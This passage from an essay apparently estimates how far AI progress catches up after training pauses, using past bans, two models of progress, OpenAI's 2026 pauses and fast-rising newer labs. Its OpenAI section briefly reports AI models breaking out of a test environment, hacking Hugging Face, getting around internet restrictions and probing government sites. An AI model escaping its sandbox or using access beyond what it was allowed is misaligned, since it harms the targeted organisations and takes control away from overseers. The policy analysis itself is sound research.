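The post offers three admittedly speculative explanations for the lack of examples. First, temporary bans tend to last or to be followed by stricter rules. US scientists paused experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the pause with guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than they were before the pause. Second, a ban drives away investors and talent, and talent returns more slowly than investment. Third, makers of the key input lose customers. That would matter for AI, which is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's own AI chips.

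The last two explanations are directly relevant to the models because they imply that spending, staff and price-performance would all fall below trend. The point about lasting bans is not, since the models assume that the restriction ends on schedule. If most past bans never ended, the lack of catch-up under them is weak evidence of what happens when a ban is lifted.

A comment on the AI Impacts blog raises a different objection. Many technologies may show no overhang because the bottleneck was research into the technology itself, and that research stopped. For AI, the bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this, since aircraft makers kept improving jet engines while nobody was working on record-breaking cars. But those cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers didn't lose business without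 them. Also, at current rates, growth in compute accounts for only about 42% of the growth in effective compute. If the objection is right, the historical cases are much better evidence about a research halt than about a training halt, during which researchers would keep working.

The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a graph tests the idea only if it shows an external pause while inputs kept improving, and the post doesn't report how many did. It discusses only a handful of candidates. They are a reason to doubt that developers would recover nearly all of a pause, but they can't distinguish a recovered fraction of 0.2 from one of 0.6. The post concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one, which in the models means a recovered fraction of zero or below.

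### Whether progress follows the calendar

Past data can help to choose between the two limiting models, full catch-up and no catch-up. In the full catch-up model, each new product reflects what the world's chips, knowledge and money make possible at that date, regardless of which products came before it. The no catch-up model assumes that each advance builds on the previous one.

If progress follows a calendar trend, it should slow after an unusually large advance until the trend catches up. If each product builds on the last, the rate shouldn't change. A researcher who checked this for AI and other technologies found that large advances did not seem to affect the later rate of progress, which favors the second view and implies little catch-up after a pause. The work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. The researcher thought the truth was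 probably closer to a third model, in which there is a limited stock of possible advances and each discovery leaves fewer to find. Under that model, a pause would leave more advances to find than if work had continued, so developers could partly catch up.

Another researcher guessed in 2023 that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later AI forward by only about six months, because investment, chip production and training new staff also take time. He thought that if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010 instead of 2020, the world might have reached its 2023 level of AI in 2018, so a ten-year head start would have shrunk to five. If the same holds in reverse, developers would recover about half of the time lost to a pause. This kind of evidence bears directly on the recovered fraction, but so far it consists of one rough analysis and one guess, and their results conflict.

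### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped part of its most advanced training, and these stoppages are the closest thing to a direct test of whether progress catches up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

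The September pause began after an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The company announced the wider halt on September 25, so some runs may have stopped for only about six days.

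| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research, product work | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
| What happened afterward | The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold | OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one |

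The table's details about continuing work come from Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

On September 28, OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently for a reason other than the pause. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, five weeks after training resumed, according to its *Safety* page. These dates are little evidence of whether progress caught up, because OpenAI hadn't published a schedule to compare them with, and a model released within weeks of a pause may have been mostly trained before it.

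The pauses were also too short to show how much progress catches up. At current rates, effective compute grows by about 16% in two weeks. A two-week pause would cause a delay of about ten days if the recovered fraction were 30%, and about four days if it were 70%. Ordinary testing can easily move a release by more than this six-day difference.

The pauses are more informative about the time and progress lost in restarting. In August, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs involving its Astra models stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, so the interruption to its largest planned run lasted longer than the official two weeks. In September, the company lost whatever progress the abandoned run had made. Both effects lower the recovered fraction, possibly below zero, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to quantify either.

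New safeguards can also delay a company for longer than the pause in which it introduces them. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. If this applied to all of the company's research and training, and its compute grew threefold a year, the company would run two months behind its old path. That is an upper limit, because the monitoring covers only some of the work, but it is four times the length of the August pause.

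Future pauses may provide better data. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as AI develops. It has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If the published data are detailed enough, outsiders could check whether models trained after a pause return to the earlier trend or improve at the same rate but stay behind it. They would need a pause of several months, or several shorter ones, to see the difference clearly.

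Even then, the result would apply only to one company pausing while others carried on. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training, but the industry as a whole never stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping its work. OpenAI's staff could still learn from competitors' new models and published research, and chipmakers had no reason to expect weaker demand.

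### Laboratories that started late

Companies that enter the field late and rise quickly seem to show that developers can rush through the steps they missed. xAI was founded in 2023 and in 2025 released Grok 4, which was trained in one of the largest runs of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, had models close to the frontier by early 2025. Both companies built weaker models first. xAI released three generations of Grok before Grok 4, so its history is evidence that developers can move through the steps quickly, not that they can skip them.

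These companies also benefited greatly from other developers' work. They could hire people who had trained large models elsewhere, read published research, and buy chips that others had already learned to use in large numbers. A newcomer can also study competitors' models to see what is possible, and even train on their outputs. After a worldwide halt, no developer would have gained the experience of the missing years for others to learn from. The speed of newcomers therefore doesn't show how large u would be for capabilities beyond the old frontier.

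If a new company can reach the pre-halt frontier in about two years, then even a halt long enough to break up every research team should add no more than roughly two years of rebuilding, provided that chips, published methods and experienced people are still available. Companies that kept their teams together would need far less time.

Late entrants are much better evidence about a pause by one company than about a pause by all of them. A company that pauses alone keeps its own experience and can copy what competitors learn in the meantime, so it may recover much of the lost time even if experience from intermediate models is essential.
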